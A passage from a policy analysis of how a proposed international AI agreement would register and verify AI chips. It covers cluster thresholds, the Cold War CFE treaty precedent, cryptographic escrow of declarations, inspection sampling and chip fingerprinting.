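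Other drafters would set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that regulate clusters by speed. The one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues starts at $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, and the one by Anthony Aguirre starts at $10^{18}$, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

A low threshold is hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Many of these do no AI work, but somebody has to check. Scher and colleagues think that finding holdings of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, that the difficulty at 1,000 is unclear, and that it may become quite difficult below 100. They accept that their threshold of 16 chips will be a challenge, and say they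 chose it partly because anything lower looked even less feasible, but they would let the agreement's technical body reduce it to 8 if necessary.

Small owners also bear more of the burden. A university laboratory with three servers might have to move them into a monitored data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, because many people already rent computing that way, but a laboratory with confidential medical data might object.

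If the threshold is high, a state can avoid declaring its chips by splitting them into smaller holdings. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model could be trained across several holdings of around 5,000 chips each. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, a state could leave ten such holdings undeclared, and their 50,000 chips could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in under six hours if the connections were good enough. Developers would normally prefer one large data center, but a ban on large training runs gives anyone evading it good reason to accept the inconvenience of using several. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

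Developers could also scatter chips across sites that each fall below the MIRI threshold. A hundred sites with 16 chips each hold 1,600 chips, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a week under the same generous assumptions. Linking the sites for one job would make them a covered cluster, so the run would be illegal, but the register would contain no sign of it. At present, slow connections between sites make such a run much less efficient. The draft's restrictions on research into training methods that work across scattered sites are meant to preserve that obstacle.

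Scher and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which states declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This gives intelligence agencies time to get better at searching, but it also gives anyone with a smaller cluster, such as one of 5,000 chips, several weeks' warning.

### How large a hidden stock would matter

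For chips, the nearest equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity is the number that could complete a forbidden run before anyone found them. If $C$ is the training limit, $s$ the speed that each chip sustains and $T$ the time before discovery, that number is

$$N = \frac{C}{s\,T}.$$

Suppose the parties expect to find a hidden cluster within 90 days. At about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per chip, the significant number is 130 chips under a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and 130,000 under a limit of $10^{27}$. If discovery takes a year, the numbers fall to 32 and 32,000.

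Seventeen servers can hold 130 H100s, which is too few for any known method of remote detection to find reliably. Judged by remote detectability, no baseline could support the MIRI limit by itself. A limit of $10^{27}$ is much easier to support. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

But the comparison with plutonium makes the stricter limit look worse than it is. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a weapon, while a model trained with slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP is probably harmless. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, had already taken about three times that much. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. If danger began at $10^{26}$ FLOP, reaching it in 90 days would take 13,000 chips, which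 is close to the number that satellites can find. Nobody knows where danger begins, and the level falls as training methods improve, so the parties would have to keep revising their significant quantity.

The formula also omits uses other than training. A hidden cluster can run existing models, including to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to make superintelligence arrive much sooner. The more capable the models are when an agreement starts, the less a baseline can rely on that judgement.

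### Why the unit matters

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. This is the closest thing to a national declaration that either the United States or China has published, but outsiders cannot tell how many chips it represents. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* explains that the ministry used a format designed for AI, which counts simpler calculations than the usual supercomputer ranking does, but the article does not identify the format.

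Chips do more operations a second when the numbers are shorter, and the MIRI draft adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 the product is $990 \times 16 = 15{,}840$, with speed in trillions of operations a second. A national total therefore converts as

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{operations per second} \times \text{bits}}{15{,}840 \times 10^{12}}.$$

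China has about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if the ministry meant 16-bit operations, 950,000 if it meant 8-bit operations, and 3.8 million if it meant 32-bit operations. Manufacturers also often quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. If the ministry's total was based on sparse speeds, each of these figures would be halved. The draft allows only the ordinary, or dense, speed.

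The 8-bit and 16-bit readings differ by 950,000 H100-equivalents solely because the number format is unstated. That difference is far larger than any hidden stock the parties would worry about. The 6,000-fold gap in the headline has a similar cause, because the headline compares the ministry's total with a voluntary list that uses a more demanding standard. The Star estimates that the total would be 120 to 230 exaflops by that standard. China has also stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the list.

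A state should therefore declare the number of chips of each model, to be converted into H100-equivalents using an agreed table. The parties would then argue openly about the table once instead of arguing about every total. Even a good table would miss some differences between chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, although its larger and faster memory lets it run large models better. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of error because they think arithmetic speed matters more than memory.

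### Which state lists each chip

Under the MIRI draft, each state is responsible for the covered clusters within its jurisdiction, whoever owns them. Malaysia, for example, would presumably list a data center that an American company owns there. If Malaysia hasn't joined the agreement, nobody lists the data center unless the United States also reports what its companies own abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by making states declare both the foreign weapons on their territory and the weapons they have sent elsewhere. An AI agreement could do the same for chips, using serial numbers to identify those that two states had both listed.

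Rented chips are simpler to declare because the renter never has them. If a Chinese company rents computing from a data center in Singapore, Singapore lists the chips, since a register that listed them by user would change by the hour. The rental matters only to whoever monitors what the chips are used for.

The draft counts chips in a warehouse because they are in the same place, and a state that could leave out crated chips could easily build a reserve. By the same logic, a truck carrying three servers is a covered cluster. Once the agreement is running, states would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, but the draft doesn't specify who lists a shipment that is at sea on the reference date. The simplest rule is that the sender lists it until the receiver confirms delivery, so that it appears exactly once and both sides have a record of it.

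The draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, and it forbids salvaging their parts without permission. These rules are strict on operators, who routinely replace failed chips, but without them an owner could report 500 working chips as dead and take them away. They can't account for chips scrapped before the agreement began, which may have no paperwork.

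Military and intelligence clusters will cause the most argument. The MIRI draft requires states to declare them but makes monitoring less intrusive, with more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may see this as unfair. But a full exemption would be worse, because a government could then keep any data center off the register by transferring it to the army, a tactic very similar to one the Soviet Union tried in 1990.

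### The Soviet tanks east of the Urals

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each state declared what it held in that area at signature, so equipment in Soviet Asia did not count.

During the two years of negotiations, the Soviet army moved equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces moved between January 1989 and signature. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* notes that this was legal because no one had yet signed the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed*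 (1990), the transfers roughly halved the number of Warsaw Pact weapons the treaty would destroy, which officials had once expected to be 100,000.

It also reduced the number of inspections, which depended on how many units and depots a state declared. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American officials had expected more than 1,900 such places in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets declared fewer than 1,000.

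American officials at first suspected that the Soviet figures were short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. But the Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington details of the transfers in October, and by January 1991 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to about 2,000 or 3,000. The Soviets also had reasons unrelated to the treaty for moving equipment, since their army was leaving Eastern Europe. So the declaration correctly left out most of the missing tanks, which had moved outside the treaty's area after negotiators drew it.

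A second dispute did more damage. The Soviets had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces and given armoured vehicles to the rocket forces. They then claimed that the treaty did not cover equipment in those services. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a commentary on the eventual settlement, the exclusion left almost 5,500 items uncounted. The other 21 signatories rejected the claim, and the White House refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviets complied, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

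The two sides settled the dispute on 14 June 1991, after seven months, and neither had to give up its reading of the treaty. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet Union capped the equipment in the disputed units at its November 1990 level. It also promised to remove as many items elsewhere as the naval units held: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It had to dispose of half the tanks, rounded up to 467, within Europe. The naval units became open to challenge inspections.

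The other states got much less for the equipment already in Asia. The Soviet Union made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It would admit no inspectors but would leave enough wreckage visible for satellites to photograph. Russia inherited the pledge and announced six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to finish. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000.

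### Choosing the date

Chips are far easier to move than tanks, and a thousand H100s fit in a truck or two. An owner who knows the reference date in advance can ship chips to a state outside the agreement, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks to Asia, or split 5,000 chips into 313 lots of 16 or fewer so that none of them counts. If later allowances depend on what a state already has, or if the agreement will limit production, as the MIRI draft permits, buyers have a reason to get as many chips as possible first. Developers would also hurry to finish large training runs, so models need their own cut-off date.

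The draft gives states 120 days from entry into force to submit their registers, but its article on chips doesn't specify the date as of which the entries must be accurate. It forbids states to scatter or reassign chips to escape the rules, but only once the agreement is in force. States could therefore do either without violating it between the first serious talks and entry into force, a period that lasted many years for START I.

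The most direct remedy is a retrospective date like START I's, which leaves owners nothing to gain by moving chips now. But inspectors can't count what was in a building last year, so they would have to rely on invoices, customs records and the operators' own inventories. Large cloud companies keep good inventories, but a small firm might have only a receipt. The date must also be earlier than when owners began to expect an agreement, so once negotiators start arguing publicly about possible dates, it is probably too late to pick a recent one.

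Negotiators could instead agree on a standstill, under which neither side moves chips while the talks continue. A complete standstill seems unlikely, because companies would have to leave the chips they ordered unused, perhaps for years, for a treaty that might never be concluded. A narrower version could stop only shipments to states outside the talks and require notice of other large transfers. Governments that already license chip exports could begin quickly. Inspections would not yet be possible, but inspectors could later compare the notices with the first register.

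The third remedy, a ban on splitting, is already in the MIRI draft. It is weak because it depends on the owner's motive. Companies sell servers and close data centers for ordinary reasons, and a firm that sold half its chips the month before will be able to give such a reason. A retrospective date would make motive irrelevant. The agreement could require any chip that was in a covered cluster on that earlier date to stay on the register wherever it goes, even if its new owner has no other chips. Owners would then gain nothing by splitting a cluster, as long as someone had recorded the serial numbers beforehand.

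## Collecting the data and writing the register

Once the rules define which chips count, each government has to find those in its territory. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. A government would have to build its first register from what owners report, then compare the reports with records that companies keep for other reasons.

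### Reports, invoices and buyouts

The obvious first step is a law requiring owners to report their AI chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, under which owners would report the chips they possess, transfer or scrap. In Scher and Thiergart's version, which they thought a government could set up in under a year, data-center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are.

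Large cloud companies could report quickly from the inventories they already keep. Smaller owners are more likely to make honest mistakes. A firm might count servers instead of chips, or assume that the operator of the building it rents will report for it. A government could catch many of these mistakes by requiring reports from both the chips' owner and the building's operator. If an operator lists a tenant that draws two megawatts and the tenant has reported nothing, officials can contact the tenant.

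Sales records are the main check on owners' reports. Scher and colleagues would collect the last few years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They expect that even classified government projects will have bought chips through a traceable seller at some point. If an invoice shows that a company bought 64 H100s but reported none, officials can start investigating from the name and address on it.

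A chip can pass through several companies between the factory and its current holder, though. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers, and some through distributors and resellers. Because following every chip would not be feasible, the study proposes tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and the final site's intake records. A register needs only each chip's current holder, but the original seller has often never dealt with that holder. The paperwork may also be false. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips over mobile networks, describes an indictment from this autumn that accuses a California server seller of using false end-user documents to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

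Some chips never appear on an invoice. Google installs many of its TPUs in its own data centers, and companies move chips between their own sites without selling them. Customs data can fill part of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work that uses such data to spot countries that serve as stopovers for restricted chips, and Epoch AI combines customs and production figures to estimate where AI chips are. But customs categories are broad. One of the codes in the cited work, 8542, covers integrated circuits in general, including the cheap ones in washing machines. Outsiders have to estimate even the total number of chips Nvidia sells, which Epoch AI does from the company's revenue and chip prices. A government with the right law could ask Nvidia for its shipping records instead.

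Scher and colleagues suggest paying reluctant owners to declare their chips. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored building with cheap electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Scher and colleagues expect payment to help most with clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, which are the hardest to find in other ways. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion, which is less than a single large AI data center. The offer would probably work best early, because once most chips are monitored, anyone planning a secret training run will pay more for unmonitored chips and could outbid the government.

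### What governments can already demand

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told owners to report the location and total capacity of any cluster that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That is over 6,000 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s. The Commerce Department had proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, and a later president might be able to use the Act again. Separately, American export rules make exporters keep their records for five years, so from late 2027 companies could lawfully destroy their records of chips shipped in late 2022.

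The European Union comes closer to having a list of data center addresses. Under rules it adopted in 2023 and 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and some other figures every year. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, this covers sites with as few as 500 chips. The rules exempt sites that serve only defense or civil protection, and they don't require operators to report their AI chips. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so officials learn which developers have used a large cluster but don't receive an inventory of its chips.

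In China, companies that sell data-center services need a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which published the 1,882-exaflop national total. The ministry probably compiled that figure from operators' reports. Outsiders can't see those reports, so they don't know whether the reports list chips by model or include companies' private machines. Beijing probably has the legal power to demand more information. It may have more trouble getting honest reports from owners of smuggled chips, since a register shared with American inspectors could help American prosecutors find the sellers. To get them, the two governments might have to agree not to use the register for prosecutions.

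None of these rules, as first adopted, requires owners to report the model, quantity and serial numbers of their AI chips. They all date from 2024 or earlier, and governments may have amended them since. Each government would probably need a new law before the treaty's deadlines started to run.

### A register in 120 days, a search of two years

The MIRI draft requires the first register within 120 days of entry into force and an update at least every 90 days after that. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips at home or abroad, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

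An appendix to the draft describes how authorities would find the chips, starting with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Officials and foreign inspectors go to the largest data centers so that nobody can remove chips; most sites keep running |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Authorities go through sales records and interview people who build and maintain data centers |
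| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners of clusters below 1,000 move them to secured buildings; the search extends to start-ups and research organisations |
| Year 2 | All above 16 | Authorities look for the remaining clusters of 16 to 100 |

Nobody has tried these proposals, and Scher and colleagues describe many of the draft's numbers as guesses. Inspectors can meet the first deadline, being at every large data center on day 1, only if governments already know where the centers are. Under the appendix, states would therefore be monitoring clusters above 1,000 before the agreement starts. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly urges states to look for chip stockpiles now. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing from the cloud instead, because chips are harder to collect once many small owners have them.

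The draft's two timetables conflict. Its text requires each state to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but under its appendix, authorities would still be finding small ones until the second year. Part of the difference is that owners are supposed to have reported all their clusters by day 100, and the later work is to find those who didn't. But if police find an unreported cluster of 40 chips on day 400, the state has been in breach since day 120, even if it searched in good faith. Most large states would probably be in the same position, and a government that had hidden a cluster on purpose could also claim to have searched in good faith.

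Drafters could fix this by making states responsible for every cluster of more than 100 chips by day 120, and for smaller ones only once somebody has reported or found them. A state would send six updates between day 120 and the end of the second year, and could add each late discovery to the next update, with a note on how it learned of the cluster. Scher and colleagues expect the missing clusters to hold few of the chips. The curve they fitted to data on AI supercomputers implies that authorities would register most chips early but most clusters late. However, supercomputers may be a poor guide to how many companies own 50 chips.

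### One entry in the register

The MIRI draft requires a register to give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their interconnects (the links that let them work together), and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". That qualifier would let an owner who has mixed chips from several sources omit the numbers by saying they are lost. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also record each chip's past owners and declared purpose, beginning when the factory makes it. Baker would also have states declare the machines that make the chips.

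The entry below is invented, as are its companies. It describes a medium-sized data center, using the draft's fields and a few others.

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Hall 2, 14 Quarry Road, Port Ellery, with coordinates | Whether the hall exists and has the roughly 4 megawatts that these chips need |
| Owner | Tarn Leasing | Whether sellers' invoices name this company, and whether its accounts show about $130 million of equipment |
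| Operator | Marram Cloud | Whether its electricity bills and maintenance records match the entry |
| Chip type | Nvidia H100 SXM | Whether the chips inside a few opened servers are the declared model |
| Count | 4,096 chips in 512 servers | Whether there are 512 servers with eight chips each |
| Serial numbers | 4,096 numbers, listed by server | Whether any chip is also listed at another site, and whether Nvidia's records show it going to this buyer |
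| Interconnect | All servers on one network, 400 gigabits a second per chip | Whether the cables join the servers into one cluster or several |
| Status | 4,000 in use, 60 spare, 36 failed | Whether the spare and failed chips are still there |
| Date | True on 1 March 2028 | Whether transfer notices explain every difference since that day |

The interconnect field is important because it affects how quickly a cluster appears able to reach the draft's $10^{24}$ FLOP limit. By the draft's assumptions, 4,096 H100s on one network would reach it in just under three days. If the operator falsely declared them as eight separate clusters of 512 chips, each cluster would appear to need about 23 days, and inspectors might plan their visits accordingly. No chip count would reveal the false entry, because every declared chip would be present.

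Inspectors use the declaration's date to decide which day's records to request. If 200 chips arrived on 5 March, after that date, their absence from the list is not an error, but inspectors should find a notice of the transfer dated at least two weeks before the chips moved.

### What a full list gives away

A rival's armed forces could use a complete register as a target list. Scher and colleagues say openly that they want chips gathered into a limited number of known places partly because these are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to strike. They hope the threat will discourage states from breaking out of the agreement, but it may also lead a general to refuse to declare a military cluster. Companies worry about competitors, because the chip types and counts would show how much computing each firm has, and the transfer notices would reveal an expansion before it was finished. Baker, Kulp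 and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

Baker found the nuclear record somewhat reassuring because nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. Warheads are a less encouraging precedent, since most states are still reluctant to make baseline declarations of them, as Glaser and Philippe (2017) observed in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. States may turn out to treat military AI clusters more like warheads than power stations.

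### Committing to a list without showing it

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a way for a state to commit to a full declaration before revealing its contents. They designed it for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea feared that such a list would guide an attack if the talks failed.

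The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash, typically 256 or 512 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or make two files with the same hash. A state can therefore publish the hash of its declaration, which is called a hash commitment, and keep the declaration secret. When the state later shows the declaration, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the file has changed.

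If an entry contained only a short description such as "4,096 H100s at Quarry Road", a rival could hash thousands of likely entries until one matched the commitment. To prevent this, the declaring state adds a long random number to each entry and keeps the number secret until it opens that entry. The entry also includes a random number from the other side, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

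One hash for the whole list would force the state to reveal everything at once, so Philippe and colleagues arrange the entries in a tree. Suppose a state has 40,000 chips at site A, 12,000 at B, 5,000 at C and 800 at D. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one number, the root, remains:

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C, h_D), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{AB}, h_{CD}).$$

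The state first publishes only the root. To open C's entry, it shows inspectors the entry with its random numbers, plus $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. The inspectors hash the entry to get $h_C$, combine it with $h_D$, combine the result with $h_{AB}$, and compare the final hash with the published root. They learn nothing about A, B or D. A state can also divide an entry into layers, revealing first that C is a data center and then, shortly before a visit, how many chips it holds.

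Suppose the state now secretly moves 2,000 chips out of C and opens the entry as if it had always said 3,000. The changed entry gives a different hash, so the root no longer matches, and the inspectors know that someone has rewritten the entry. If the state opens the original entry instead, they will find 3,000 chips where it declared 5,000 and ask about the missing 2,000.

The escrow cannot stop a state from leaving something out at the start. If the state had 6,000 more chips at site E and never put them in the tree, the root would still be valid. Inspectors could open all four entries and count every chip at A, B, C and D without finding anything wrong.

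Philippe and colleagues make omissions riskier by giving every square on a map its own place in the tree, including the empty ones. Dividing North Korea into squares one minute of latitude and longitude across gives 151,200 places, though it is expected to have only 100 to 200 sites. If American intelligence suspected a site, it could ask North Korea to reveal what it had recorded for that square. If the site was listed, both sides could wait for a later inspection. If the square was empty, a special inspection would follow, and North Korea could no longer add the site and claim to have listed it from the start. But the other side has to know which square to ask about, so the escrow only helps once somebody has found the site by other means.

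The same method would work for a larger country. The contiguous United States would need about 5 million squares, which an ordinary computer could handle, and proving one entry would take 23 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Density is more of a problem than size, because a square in a city center might contain dozens of small clusters, and opening it to show one would reveal the others. Each crowded square would therefore need a smaller tree of its own.

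Chips also move more than the items in Philippe and colleagues' main example, where North Korea would agree to keep everything at its nuclear sites in place. For inventories that change, they suggest signing a new commitment at regular intervals, each including a hash of the one before. If a state did this with each 90-day update in the MIRI draft, it could not replace any earlier version of its register unnoticed, even one from a year ago.

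Until the state opens the escrowed entries, nobody can add them up, so the other parties can't compare its holdings with the number of chips made. A state could publish its national total at the start and put only the breakdown by site in escrow, and the opened entries would eventually have to add up to that total. If the state chose which entries to open first, it would probably pick sites that its rivals already know about, so inspectors would learn more from a random choice. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly suggests using public random-number generators to select missile silos that a state would then show to be empty.

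Much of an AI register may not need such secrecy. Satellites and company announcements already reveal many of the largest data centers, so states could list civilian clusters openly and put only military and intelligence clusters in escrow. But rivals would most want to see the clusters in escrow, and might soon demand that the state open that part of the register.

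## Checking that the declared chips are where the register says

Inspectors could check a data center's register entry with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labor. A first procedure would probably combine nuclear practice, Baker's sketch of how to verify chip accounts, and the advice to American export officials in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

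### The first inspection

Take the invented data center at Port Ellery, which is declared to hold 4,096 H100s in 512 servers. Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors a floor plan, a map showing which rack each server is in, the serial numbers, and the names of the staff who will show them around. As under START, the operator stops moving chips once the inspectors name the site. The inspectors post people at the exits and at the doors of rooms they haven't reached yet because, as Baker points out, an operator could move hidden chips from room to room ahead of them. They also have to search bags, since a single chip fits in a backpack.

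The inspectors then compare the floor plan with the building, a step the IAEA calls design information verification. They measure rooms, look for space that the plan leaves out, and follow the power cables and cooling pipes, since a secret server room would need both. They also open cupboards, because chips in storage don't need power or cooling.

Next the inspectors count the racks and the servers in each. At four servers to a rack, Port Ellery has 128 racks, and two people could count them in a morning. To learn what is inside the servers, the inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the register, open the servers that should contain them, and read the numbers on the chips.

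Labels can be faked, however. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three people conspired to ship American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the servers should have been. The manufacturer's auditors inspected some of these replicas in August 2025, and the group later prepared some for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. No court has tested these allegations. A government could surely make better replicas than the ones described here.

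So inspectors should check their guides' credentials, examine the stickers for tampering, and make sure that the machines work. One way to test a server is to disconnect it from the network, start it, give it a large calculation using numbers they have just chosen, and time it. An empty case wouldn't return a result, and Nvidia's older A100 would produce the right result too slowly, since it does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of the H100's speed. If the server were still connected, an H100 somewhere else could do the work.

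After the inspectors leave, their count stays valid only if they have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the chips since. They can fix tags to the servers that break if someone peels them off, seal the storeroom that holds the 60 spare and 36 failed chips, and put cameras at the exits. Seals on the working servers would be a nuisance because technicians open them to replace failed parts, so it's probably better to log every part that enters or leaves the hall and compare the log with the video. Baker would also put cameras in rooms that supposedly contain no chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes tamper-proof cameras and in-person inspectors, mainly to monitor what the chips are doing. If the cameras fail for long, as happened in Iran, the inspectors may have to count the chips again.

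### How many chips to check

Suppose a register lists $N$ chips, $D$ of the entries are false, and inspectors check $n$ entries at random. Each false entry has a chance of $n/N$ of being in the sample, so the chance that all $D$ escape is about $(1 - n/N)^D$. If the parties accept a chance $\beta$ of missing them all, the sample they need is

$$n \approx N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right).$$

The table gives the result for a site with 100,000 declared chips and a 5% chance of a miss. The times assume that ten pairs of inspectors work at once and spend ten minutes on each chip.

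| False entries | Chips to check | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 2,950 | 49 hours |
| 10 | 25,900 | 430 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 1,580 hours |

Baker uses a slightly different formula, which allows the same chip to be picked twice. It gives nearly the same answers, 298 and 2,994 for the first two rows.

The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of entries that are false. If 1% are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, even at a site with a million chips. But the number of false entries that would be dangerous depends on the training limit and doesn't grow with the size of the country, so inspectors need more checks in a country with more chips. Under the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, 130 H100s are enough for a forbidden run in 90 days. If a country declares 2 million chips and 130 of the entries are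 false, inspectors need about 46,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If danger begins at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the dangerous number is 13,000 false entries, and about 460 checks are enough.

Those 460 chips might be in hundreds of different buildings. Inspectors could travel less by choosing some sites at random and sampling chips only there, but they would miss the false entries if the state had put them all at a site they didn't choose. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If inspectors recognise a replica only half the time, they need about twice as many checks, and if they never recognise one, checking all 100,000 chips wouldn't help.

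The state must fix its list before anyone draws the sample. An operator that knew the 299 selected entries in advance could make those accurate and invent the rest. If it could edit the list after the draw, it could delete the false entries before the inspection. A hash commitment prevents such edits. Both sides can then contribute random numbers to the draw so that neither controls it. During the visit, inspectors should reveal their choices a few at a time, because a technician with an hour's notice could move a real chip to an empty slot. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that an operator can't always explain a missing chip by saying it has just been moved elsewhere.

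A sample drawn from the register tests only whether its entries are correct, so all 299 checks can succeed while 5,000 unlisted chips run in the next hall. To find unlisted chips within a declared site, inspectors have to pick rack slots at random and check the chips they find there against the register. This method won't find chips in an undeclared building.

### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

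A secret key inside a chip identifies it more reliably than a sticker, which someone could copy. Nvidia's newer data-center chips hold such a key and use it to sign a report on their own condition. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence software sends this report to an Nvidia service, which checks the signature and returns a pass or a fail.

This has weaknesses as evidence between governments. Beijing would have to accept an American company's word about American chips, and Washington would presumably have to accept Huawei's word about Chinese ones. Fleet Intelligence also makes this check only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H100 or H200.

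A state might also be able to steal the keys. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's system isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Such an attacker might be able to extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. The state could then move the chip elsewhere and leave a decoy with a copy of the key to answer in its place.

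Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a different starting number, or seed, each time, which changes the race, so an owner can't replay an old answer. They tested the method on 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time.

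That is encouraging, but 24 chips is a very small test for a system that would have to tell millions apart. Tee and Happel say they still need to show that the fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes, and that nobody can simulate a chip or speed up the program. A speedup would matter a great deal if the test is also meant to establish where the chip is. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making it 1% faster would save an owner about 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel through fiber to a chip 2,900 kilometers away and back.

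The plan is to record each chip's fingerprints before it is sold. For chips already in use, inspectors could do this at the first inspection at the earliest. A later match would show that the chip is the one they saw on that visit, but not where it had been before.

### Finding a chip from a distance

Most remote location checks rely on the time a chip takes to answer a signal. If the reply arrives through fiber two milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. Sending signals from several computers in known places can narrow down the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the idea on rented chips with 167 such computers. It placed one chip within 270 kilometers of its declared site and another within 44, and rejected all 11 decoys.

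The time a chip takes to reply is often enough to identify the country it is in, which is what export officials usually want to know, but checking a register requires identifying the building. The owner can also delay the reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Unless the reply depends on something only that chip can produce, another computer at the declared site could send it instead.

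*5G CATS* proposes using the mobile phone network to tighten the location check. In simulation, its system rejected every attempt to relay signals over 300 kilometers of fiber. The system guards against fake phone masts by comparing the chip's response with the phone company's records. That seems reasonable against smugglers, but a government that wanted to hide chips could probably pressure its phone companies.

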